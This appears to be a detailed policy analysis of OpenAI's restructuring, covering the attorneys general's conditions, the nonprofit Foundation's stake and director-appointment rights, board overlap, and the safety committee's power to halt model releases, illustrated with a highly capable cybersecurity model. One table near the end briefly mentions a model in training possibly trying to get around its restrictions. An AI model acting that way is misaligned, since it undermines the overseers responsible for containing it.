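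OpenAI came closer to making an argument against nonprofit control in December 2024, when it wrote that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. Not For Private Gain replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so helped the mission, and only could not favor them at the mission's expense.

The eventual deal supports the critics on this point. OpenAI completed its restructuring with the nonprofit still appointing the company's directors, and on the same day Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path". The nonprofit evidently did not have to give up control entirely for OpenAI to raise capital. But it did lose its direct management of the business, so investors might not have accepted the old structure.

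### What changed between May and October

When OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, some critics thought "control" might mean very little. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the old subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the two. It asked the attorneys general to require a mission-first duty in the new company's charter, along with a power to fire its directors and executives or some other way to enforce the duty.

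OpenAI replied to the petition three days later, promising that the nonprofit could remove the company's directors at any time and block a sale or a change of mission. It did not change its position on the directors' duty, which it described as the ordinary PBC balancing test. By October it had accepted that directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. That concession is good evidence that the two offices gained something by continuing to negotiate after the May announcement.

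Others had urged the attorneys general to continue investigating. Aguilar and Bracy (2025), in *Why California’s attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI*, noted that days after promising to remain a nonprofit, OpenAI announced a nearly $6.5 billion deal to buy io, a startup created by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Fred Blackwell, the head of the San Francisco Foundation, still wanted the nonprofit's assets in an independent public trust, according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*.

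### Leverage on both sides

OpenAI's funding deadline was the attorneys general's greatest bargaining advantage. OpenAI had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A state could have endangered that money with a lawsuit serious enough to last into January, even if it eventually lost.

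Bonta's office declined in April to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which left it free to bring its own case or negotiate its own settlement.

But the attorneys general also had reason to be careful about threatening to sue. Nearly all of the nonprofit's wealth was its interest in the business, so a lawsuit that drove investors away would have reduced the value of the assets the attorneys general were supposed to protect.

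OpenAI could threaten to leave California. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that the company's leaders had discussed doing so if the state obstructed the restructuring, and that $19 billion in funding was at stake. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move. About two weeks before the deal closed, Altman assured Bonta that OpenAI would stay and expand, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable.

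Moving would have been a poor way to escape the law. OpenAI could hardly have relocated its headquarters, staff and charitable assets before the end of the year, and Delaware would have kept its authority over the company wherever it went. The threat to California's economy was more credible. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and puts OpenAI's economic impact in the state at more than $1 billion a year.

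Those paragraphs have little to do with charity law. A charity meant to benefit all of humanity does not do so better by having its offices in San Francisco, although keeping it there does help California supervise it. Bonta listed the promise to stay among the concessions he won, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. It is hard to tell what he gave up for it, if anything, but an elected official who wants a company's jobs is not ideally placed to bargain with it over safety.

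OpenAI first hired lobbyists in Sacramento in 2024, to oppose AI bills. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) described heavy lobbying by the company before Bonta's decision.

Bonta also used the talks to raise problems with OpenAI's products. In September 2025, he discussed chatbots' harm to children with Altman after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. He was "encouraged" by the discussion, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

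### What the nonprofit's stake was worth

In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI's nonprofit might receive a stake in the company worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this would be about 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or about 9% at the reported $340 billion valuation for the funding round then under way.

The Foundation ended up with 26%, or about $130 billion. Much of the increase in dollars came from the company's rising value. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the final figures, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth roughly $44 billion to $96 billion. The larger share accounts for the remaining $34 billion to $86 billion. That is a large improvement, but the attorneys general cannot take credit for all of it, because the $30 billion figure was only a press report about an unfinished negotiation.

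Critics had proposed higher benchmarks. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, estimated in October 2024 that control of OpenAI alone was worth at least $30 billion. If he was right, the stake reported in January would have paid the nonprofit for control but given it almost nothing for its share of future profits.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wanted at least $97.4 billion, which Musk and other investors had bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham and argued that it was irrelevant because control was not changing hands. The Foundation's final stake is worth more in dollars than the bid. The bid was about 32% of the $300 billion that OpenAI was reportedly worth at the time, but Musk's group was also bidding for control, and the Foundation kept its power to appoint directors.

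It is much harder to compare the new stake with what the nonprofit had before. The nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the old subsidiary, but was also entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those caps, so nobody outside the negotiations can reliably value that right.

Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion, a number chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, and ignore the warrant and any later dilution:

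| Total profits paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.32 trillion | $340 billion | $343 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the Foundation does far better under the new arrangement if OpenAI becomes very profitable, but far worse if OpenAI becomes as profitable as the designers of the caps thought AGI might make it. The break-even point is about a third above the total of the caps. If the real caps were much higher than $1 trillion, the nonprofit gave up a claim that would probably never have paid anything, but if they were lower, it may have given up a very large sum.

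The warrant is presumably meant to replace some of this lost upside. It is triggered by a tenfold rise in the company's value, which from a $500 billion starting point means about $5 trillion. OpenAI describes the additional equity as significant but does not give the number of shares. Warrants for 1% and 20% of the company would both fit that description, yet lead to very different judgments of the deal.

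Not For Private Gain also worried that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favoring speed over caution. This worry is strongest if the 15 years in the warrant's terms are a deadline, as the coalition understood them. OpenAI's website describes a tenfold rise "after 15 years", which would give the Foundation less reason to hurry.

The 26% figure also leaves out a right that is hard to price. Under the old structure, the nonprofit was to govern any AGI that OpenAI built, and Microsoft had no rights to it. Microsoft now keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after AGI arrives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. This change may have been a bigger loss than the profits for a charity whose whole purpose concerns AGI.

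Bonta's decision not to object relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The two offices and Moelis could ask for the missing terms. Without them, the public can see that 26% is better than 9% or 19% but cannot check whether the exchange was fair.

### Suing, staying silent or setting conditions

A lawsuit made good sense against the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost all control. The case was weaker after May 2025. The states could still have argued that the nonprofit was giving up too much, but they would have had to persuade a judge that a charity had abandoned its mission while keeping the power to appoint every director. Even if they had won, a judge deciding whether the transaction was lawful would have had little reason to design a safety committee or make executives meet the attorney general every quarter.

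Bonta and Jennings could also have let the deal close without comment, which would have preserved all their claims. But courts are reluctant to unwind a large transaction after investors have relied on it, and the states would have gained no new rights to information or notice in the meantime.

By setting conditions, the attorneys general got commitments they probably could not have won in court. In return, OpenAI's investors got the assurance they wanted. Bonta protected himself somewhat, because his promise not to object holds only if OpenAI gave his office accurate and complete information. Still, a future attorney general who argued that the restructuring itself was unlawful would have to explain why the office had agreed to it.

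Conditions were a reasonable choice by October 2025, but the timing is open to criticism because OpenAI's funding deadline was still two months away. The states might have used that time to insist on more directors who serve only the Foundation, or on publication of the warrant's terms, though OpenAI may already have refused. Once the deal closed, the deadline no longer gave the states leverage, and any later dispute would have to rest on the text they had signed.

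### Reactions to the deal

Jennings said the agreement would let OpenAI remain "a global innovator" while strengthening the guardrails on its technology. She called the negotiation long and intensive, and warned that her office was willing to go to court. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), Delaware Senator Chris Coons said he was "thrilled" and praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control, giving the company flexibility to compete, and reinforcing Delaware's position in corporate governance.

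Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, as saying that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". The review took more than a year, so "hastily" is unfair. His legal point is stronger, because the California memorandum does not decide anyone's rights in other lawsuits, and a promise not to object is not a finding that OpenAI did nothing wrong.

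The experts in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* were more concerned about the people who would run the new structure. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role", but said the committee's value would depend on its members and how close they were to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the committee to be more independent. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation objected that the same people could sit on both boards, and saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

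Weissman went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to when it fired Altman in 2023, but failed. The deal gives the Foundation clearer legal powers over safety decisions than that board had, but no protection from the kind of pressure that brought Altman back.

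## Writing conditions that keep the nonprofit in control

Fifteen of the 21 paragraphs of commitments in the California memorandum concern who controls OpenAI's business and what information the attorney general gets about it. Whether these terms give the Foundation real control depends partly on what the other shareholders can do, but even more on whether the Foundation's directors will stand up to a company that most of them also help run.

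### A shared mission

The company's mission must be identical to the Foundation's. OpenAI wrote the mission into Article III of the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document a Delaware corporation files with the state. A PBC can name almost any public benefit, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's December 2024 plan had not committed the new company to the nonprofit's mission. If the company had promised to make useful AI tools widely available, for example, its directors would have had to balance profit against a benefit the company would provide largely by selling its product.

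The conditions protect the Foundation's own mission less firmly. California's wording says the current mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which sets the mission at that date but does not expressly rule out a later amendment. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission, but the notice clause does not mention changes to the Foundation's own mission. Charity law probably makes up for this, because the Foundation's directors owe their duty to its existing mission and hold the Foundation's assets for that purpose.

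The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the Charter's promise to stop competing if a safety-conscious rival nears AGI first is not in the certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

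### The right to choose directors

The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors as long as it holds its Class N stock. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. The certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The one share above the round number may well be the single Class N share.

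The Foundation's right to appoint directors is separate from its equity stake, so the right survives dilution. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. Its right to appoint directors did not change.

Class N stock could protect the charity's mission, but it could also entrench OpenAI's management, depending on who sits on the Foundation's board. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off Musk's takeover bid. Not For Private Gain argued that if the Foundation's directors are mainly loyal to the company, these rights mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

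The Foundation's power over the chief executive is less direct than before. In *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, Drecksler (2026) cites David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness. Schizer says that under bylaws adopted in October 2025, it takes two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it.

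The company had six nonemployee directors when the restructuring closed, so at least four would have had to agree. A majority of the Foundation's board could avoid this requirement by first replacing the company directors who disagreed, but that would take extra steps in a crisis like the one in November 2023.

### How shareholders can remove directors

The conditions give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but not the sole power to remove them. Not For Private Gain interprets the certificate of incorporation to mean that shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

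How much this weakens the Foundation depends on which shares can vote for directors. The California memorandum suggests that Class B common stock can. It restricts new stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors" but exempts some issues of Class B, an exemption that would be unnecessary if Class B had no such vote. The certificate also authorizes about 5.5 billion preferred shares, which may vote too.

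Suppose that each share has one vote, that the Foundation votes its whole stake against removal, and that the threshold is two-thirds of all votes. The other shareholders' required level of agreement is then two-thirds divided by the fraction of votes the Foundation does not hold:

| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of the other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% (at closing) | 90% |
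| 22.3% (estimate after the March 2026 funding round) | 86% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 0% (if it sold its whole stake) | 67% |

On these assumptions, the Foundation's 26% gave it strong protection at closing. If Microsoft had voted with the Foundation, removal would have been impossible, because everyone else together held only 47%. If new share issues dilute the two stakes at the same rate, Microsoft and the Foundation can together block a removal until the Foundation's stake falls to about 16%. But Microsoft is the shareholder with the most reason to lead a removal effort if the Foundation holds back a profitable model.

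The protection would be weaker if another class of stock carried several votes per share, or if the Foundation sold shares to pay for its charitable work. A charity with nearly all its wealth in one company has a good financial reason to sell some of its shares, but each sale would make it easier for other shareholders to remove a director.

Even a successful revolt would have limited results. On the seven-member board that OpenAI had at closing, shareholders could have removed two directors in a year, but the Foundation would have chosen their replacements, so investors could not have installed their own candidates. Investors could still remove the directors most willing to put safety ahead of revenue, which could discourage the remaining directors from doing so.

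### Changes the Foundation can block

The company needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change. For some of them, the Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it approves the change.

| Proposed change | Foundation's written approval | 21 days' notice to attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the company's governance guidelines | Required | Not required |
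| Change the company's mission | Required | Required |
| Sell or merge the company, or sell material assets | Required | Required if control changes |
| Issue more Class N shares | Required | Required if a charter amendment materially reduces the Foundation's Class N rights |
| Create other stock that votes on directors | Required, with exceptions for Class B | Same as for Class N shares |
| Change the certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm | Required | Required for material charter changes |
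| Move either headquarters out of California | Not on the approval list | Required by California only |

The approval list protects well against obvious attempts to take control from the Foundation. For example, the company's managers cannot merge the company into another business whose board the Foundation does not choose, or give Microsoft the right to appoint three directors.

The exceptions for Class B stock allow some dilution. The company does not need the Foundation's written approval to issue Class B shares for an acquisition. One acquisition would rarely matter much, because the company would have to issue new shares equal to 30% of the existing ones to reduce the Foundation's share from 26% to 20%. But a company that pays for many acquisitions in stock could considerably reduce the Foundation's share of a removal vote over the years.

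The list also omits most of the decisions that determine what kind of company OpenAI is. The Foundation has no specific veto over the budget, lobbying, military contracts, the choice of products or a stock market listing, although a listing might involve one of the changes on the list. It can influence these decisions through the directors it appoints, who must usually balance the mission against stockholders' interests. However, the Foundation's safety committee has an approval right over safety and security decisions.

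### What the attorneys general get to see

The 21-day notice period is only one day longer than the one in California's nonprofit statute, but it covers a loss of control that the statute might not cover, because the statute's test is based on asset values.

California's rule on incomplete notices applies here too, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with a vague letter and supply the details on day 20. The attorney general can also request more information.

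A state that objects still has to persuade the Foundation to refuse consent, or ask a court to intervene. Three weeks is a short time to prepare a lawsuit over a merger that OpenAI's lawyers may have been planning for months. The memorandum helps a little by letting the attorney general keep experts under contract in advance and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. Delaware has an equivalent right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

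Although the agreement emphasizes safety, California's expert clause covers only the review of transactions that require 21 days' notice. Bonta's office could use the clause to pay an investment bank to study a proposed merger, but not to pay engineers to test a new model or investigate a security failure. The state would have to find money for that work elsewhere.

The regular meetings have a wider scope. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior members of the company every quarter, or more often if necessary. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".

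These terms require OpenAI's people to be "available", so a busy or uninterested attorney general could let the meetings lapse. They also don't list documents OpenAI must bring, so an executive could describe a safety problem in general terms without handing over the internal report on it. The meetings are probably most useful as a way for the state's lawyers to learn what to demand under their investigative powers, since it is hard to subpoena a report they don't know exists.

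The headquarters condition is weaker than Bonta's announcement suggested. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in California, subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded that the mission required a move to Texas, they could argue that the memorandum allows it after 21 days' notice. Delaware has no such condition.

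### Access to models and staff

A nonprofit board can have complete legal control of a business and still know very little about it. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). At the same trial, another former director, Tasha McCauley, described growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

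The conditions include a Support and Services Agreement between the Foundation and the company. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, intellectual property, models and employees, free of charge, when the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

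The Foundation's access to the company's unreleased models is one of the strongest terms in the memorandum. A regulator might spend years in court trying to get the same access to an AI lab. In principle, the Foundation could ask for a team of engineers to examine a model's behavior and overrule the company if it complained about the cost. The main restriction is that access to research and intellectual property must preserve the property's value. The company could cite this restriction to keep outside researchers away from its trade secrets.

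But the Foundation has to request the information the agreement entitles it to, and without its own technical staff, it may not know what to ask for. It could borrow the company's employees, but they would be checking their own employer's work and would presumably want to return to their old jobs.

### Who counts as independent

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest.

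Rules like these mainly keep managers from dominating the board. For instance, Altman cannot sit on the committee that sets his pay. They are less useful for finding directors who will accept lower revenue for the sake of the mission. A director who runs a company that buys OpenAI's models may owe Altman nothing personally but still have a strong interest in getting the next model on time.

Not For Private Gain counted six people with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors in September 2026. Bret Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.

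None of this shows that a director has made a bad decision. People who understand the AI industry often have business in it, and managers might more easily mislead a board without them. Still, letting the company's board judge its own members' independence is a weak safeguard. The states could have asked for the right to object to a particular finding, or at least to see the reasons for it.

### The same people on both boards

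At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so using their power to replace the company's directors would largely have meant replacing themselves.

Suppose the Foundation wants fifty of the company's engineers for a year to study a safety problem. As company directors, the seven might refuse because the project would delay a profitable product. As Foundation directors, they could overrule that refusal, but only by deciding that the mission requires something they had just rejected as too expensive. It is much more likely that nobody would make the request.

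*Not For Private Gain* argued that even the most conscientious directors would find it hard to keep the two roles apart. It added that the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if they ended up loyal primarily to the company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* went further and described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

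The states address the overlap between the two boards mainly by requiring annual training for directors who serve on both. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers must teach them the duties they owe in each role. Training can help a well-meaning director notice that a question belongs to the Foundation, and it makes it harder to claim ignorance later, but it cannot make a director want to vote against a company he or she has spent years building. The arrangement is also odd because the compliance officer works for the company that these directors supervise.

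The training condition has a legal problem as well. Its stated aim is to ensure that the directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is correct for the Foundation's board, and for the company's board when it decides safety and security issues. On everything else, Delaware law requires the company's directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests. A good training session would have to explain when the same person may consider those interests and when they must ignore them.

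The memorandum also requires conflict-of-interest policies, under which directors normally must disclose a conflict and step aside. That works when one or two people have a conflict. But if the Foundation and the company had been in a dispute at closing and every director with two roles had stepped aside, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, would have remained to decide it.

The conditions therefore required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean that an existing member had to leave the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice said its version required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board, so a new recruit would clearly count. OpenAI appointed one in September 2026.

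Two directors can ask awkward questions, insist that the minutes record their objections and decide a matter when the others step aside, but they cannot outvote six or more colleagues. They would have more influence if the conditions reserved certain decisions for them, such as whether the Foundation should enforce its contracts with the company.

### The case for overlapping boards

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit. Parent organizations usually put their own people on a subsidiary's board because they know what the parent wants. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders might learn about problems late, misunderstand them, and spend its time fighting with the company. It might also have more trouble persuading employees to accept a decision they disliked,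 which was a large part of the trouble in 2023.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, are skeptical of giving more power to guardians of a mission. They argue that Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever used to own, is the only earlier company that let self-appointed guardians override investors in this way. They say the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. A Foundation board with no stake in the company's success could make similarly harmful mistakes.

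Fried and Reiter are right to worry about boards that choose their own members, even though one ice cream company is weak evidence about an AI lab. Neither state gained a say in who joins the Foundation's board, so a board that defers to the company can choose successors who will do the same. An attorney general can still sue the directors if they betray their mission.

The argument about information justifies some overlap between the two boards, but not an almost identical membership. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, yet he can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive. OpenAI could give other Foundation directors the same rights. Three or four people on both boards would be enough to keep the two organizations in touch, and the Foundation's other directors could then judge the company without reviewing their own work.

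Anthropic separates the roles more clearly. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the founders control the shareholder votes that choose the other three. The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power because it appoints the whole board, but Anthropic's trustees are in a better position to dismiss a director who has neglected the mission.

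### Control before and after

The restructuring looks like a defeat or a victory for the nonprofit depending on whether the baseline is the old structure or the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024. The table compares both with the structure OpenAI adopted.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's role in the business | Managed it | Minority shareholder | Appoints directors, vetoes listed changes and approves safety decisions |
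| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Must most of the business's directors be independent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attorneys general's view of the business | Through the nonprofit's management | Almost none | Through the Foundation's powers and the conditions |

The nonprofit gained a great deal compared with the December 2024 plan, which would have given it no more say over AI than any other shareholder of its size.

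The nonprofit lost the right to run the business in the restructuring. Before then, its board could have cancelled a product or refused a contract because it did not serve the mission. The Foundation can now do that directly only when safety or security is at stake. For anything else, it has to appoint directors who share its view and hope that they strike the balance it wants.

The attorneys general may nevertheless see more of OpenAI than they did before. They had legal authority over the nonprofit the whole time it managed the business, but as Not For Private Gain observed, they could use that authority or ignore it. The conditions give them scheduled meetings, advance notice and specific promises to check. They probably have a better chance of learning about a problem, even though their legal reach into everyday business decisions is narrower.

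Investors did not seem alarmed by continued nonprofit control. SoftBank had invested $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. After OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" for SoftBank, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. But he said this five months before OpenAI accepted the rule that forbids directors to consider investors' interests at all when they decide safety and security issues.

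## Giving a safety committee the power to stop a release

The Foundation's safety committee, a small group of Foundation directors, can stop the company from releasing an AI model. The Foundation doesn't have to replace any of the company's directors to do this. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the California memorandum set out the committee's powers, and Delaware's terms are nearly the same. The Delaware Department of Justice calls the committee a "critical decision maker" on safety and security.

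These powers are fairly clear for a model about to be released to the public, but much less clear for one still in training or used only by OpenAI's staff.

### Who sits on the committee

OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024 to advise the board (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, Altman was a member, and it had 90 days to make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee that September and that it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

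Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's new chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to Fortune (2025), the committee still had four members just after the restructuring.

Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He previously worked at OpenAI, advised the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems acting in people's interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. Whether he has a seat matters because the conditions gave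 OpenAI a year to have a second Foundation director who isn't on the company's board.

Only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on both boards when the restructuring closed, so three of the four people who could halt a release were also responsible for the company's business. If all three are still on the committee and it decides by majority vote, Kolter and Christiano can't stop a release unless at least one of them agrees.

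The conditions do not protect the chair's position either. They name Kolter as chair at closing but set no term. The other Foundation directors could presumably replace him with someone more agreeable, as long as the new chair did not sit on the company's board.

### An approval right created by contract

A shareholder's committee ordinarily has no authority over a company's products. The memorandum from the California Attorney General therefore requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract that gives the safety committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Bonta's office must promptly receive the contract and any material amendments, so it might not see an amendment until both sides have signed it. The Foundation must give the office advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum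 notice period for these changes, whereas it requires 21 days' notice for a change of control.

The memorandum describes the committee's approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but OpenAI's own accounts of that practice describe something weaker than a requirement to ask before acting. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that company leaders would brief the committee on major releases, and that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board".

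OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for models that could cause severe harm, leaves the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone he designates. The committee "can review" these decisions, and the board may reverse them. If the contract follows this practice closely, the company may be free to launch a model unless the committee objects in time.

The memorandum is more definite about what the committee can do once it steps in. The committee can require "mitigation measures", such as more testing or a smaller group of initial users, and can halt the release of a model or AI system. It can do this even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

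The power to go beyond the thresholds matters because the *Preparedness Framework* tracks only three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A chatbot could worsen its users' depression without crossing any of the thresholds. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune, Kolter said the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues".

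The committee could also require OpenAI to keep its original safeguards even when the framework allows it to lower them. The framework allows this if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that OpenAI announces the change, shows that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the other developer.

Paragraph 12 of the memorandum commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but it does not specify any, so the company could comply by doing very little. The committee's power to hold back a product protects teenagers more than this promise does.

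### What the public cannot read

Two documents define the committee's powers, and neither is public. The first is a unanimous written consent of 15 September 2024, a resolution that all of the nonprofit's directors signed instead of voting at a meeting. The memorandum quotes one phrase from it. The second is the contract between the Foundation and the company.

Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the company must submit every release for approval, whether it may go ahead if the committee does not reply, how many members it takes to halt a release, or whether the full Foundation board can overrule the committee. A board can normally overrule its own committees, and most Foundation directors also sat on the company's board at closing.

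Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the written consent and any other documents that describe the committee's responsibilities. The contract may contain security details that OpenAI should keep secret, but the committee's voting rules seem unlikely to help an attacker.

### Deciding on the mission alone

The company's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission when they address safety and security issues. The memorandum ties this rule to section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate change how the board manages a company's business.

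A large investor might argue that a certificate cannot override the balancing that Delaware's PBC statute requires. That argument would be awkward for an investor who bought stock in a company whose public certificate contained the rule, but a lawsuit could still make directors nervous about using the rule.

Directors also have to decide which issues the rule covers. For example, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models in training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Directors must not consider what the monitoring budget costs stockholders if it is a safety issue, but they must do so if it is an ordinary spending decision. The rule expressly covers everything the committee's members do in that role, so the committee can probably bring such an issue under the rule by taking it up.

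The rule excludes profit as a reason but does not require caution. A director might sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly would help humanity, or would keep a less careful competitor from taking the lead. OpenAI's lawyers made a similar argument about competitors in 2025. A director who mainly cared about the share price could give the same reasons, and an attorney general would have trouble proving they were insincere.

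Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission. Such records would help, but people who expect a state lawyer to read their minutes tend to be careful about what they write, so the minutes may omit other considerations.

Another gap is that the rule names the company's board and the members of the safety committee, but not the company's executives. When Altman approves a release as chief executive, the rule does not clearly apply to him, even though he is also a director. Unless the committee or the company's board reviews the release, a model could therefore reach the public without any decision that the rule clearly governs.

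### One model from training to release

The committee could have acted in the case of Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A Critical model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, models at the lower "High" level need adequate safeguards before deployment, while Critical models also need them during development.

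OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a model and summarize the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model appears dangerous, they also prepare a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the remaining risk. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The panel makes a recommendation, but the chief executive can decide without it.

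In early August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security controls and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model two days later.

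The table shows what the committee could have done with a model like Astra at each stage. The committee's power to halt is explicit only for releases.

| Stage | What the committee could do | What it would need to know | Who would probably tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ask for better containment, or object to continuing | How capable the model is becoming, and whether it has tried to get around its restrictions | Company executives |
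| Use by OpenAI's staff | Ask for limits on the model's access and tools | How it behaved in training, and which systems it can reach | Company executives |
| Decision to release | Require mitigations or halt the release | Both reports, and any disagreement among the staff who wrote them | Company executives, or Kolter from the board's papers |
| After release | Require further mitigations | How people are misusing the model, and which safeguards have failed | Company executives, users or the press |

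Almost four weeks passed between the first warning about Astra and its release. If the committee received the evidence in early August, it probably had enough time to review the model. If it first saw the evidence when OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had two days, which was very little time to review a model this dangerous.

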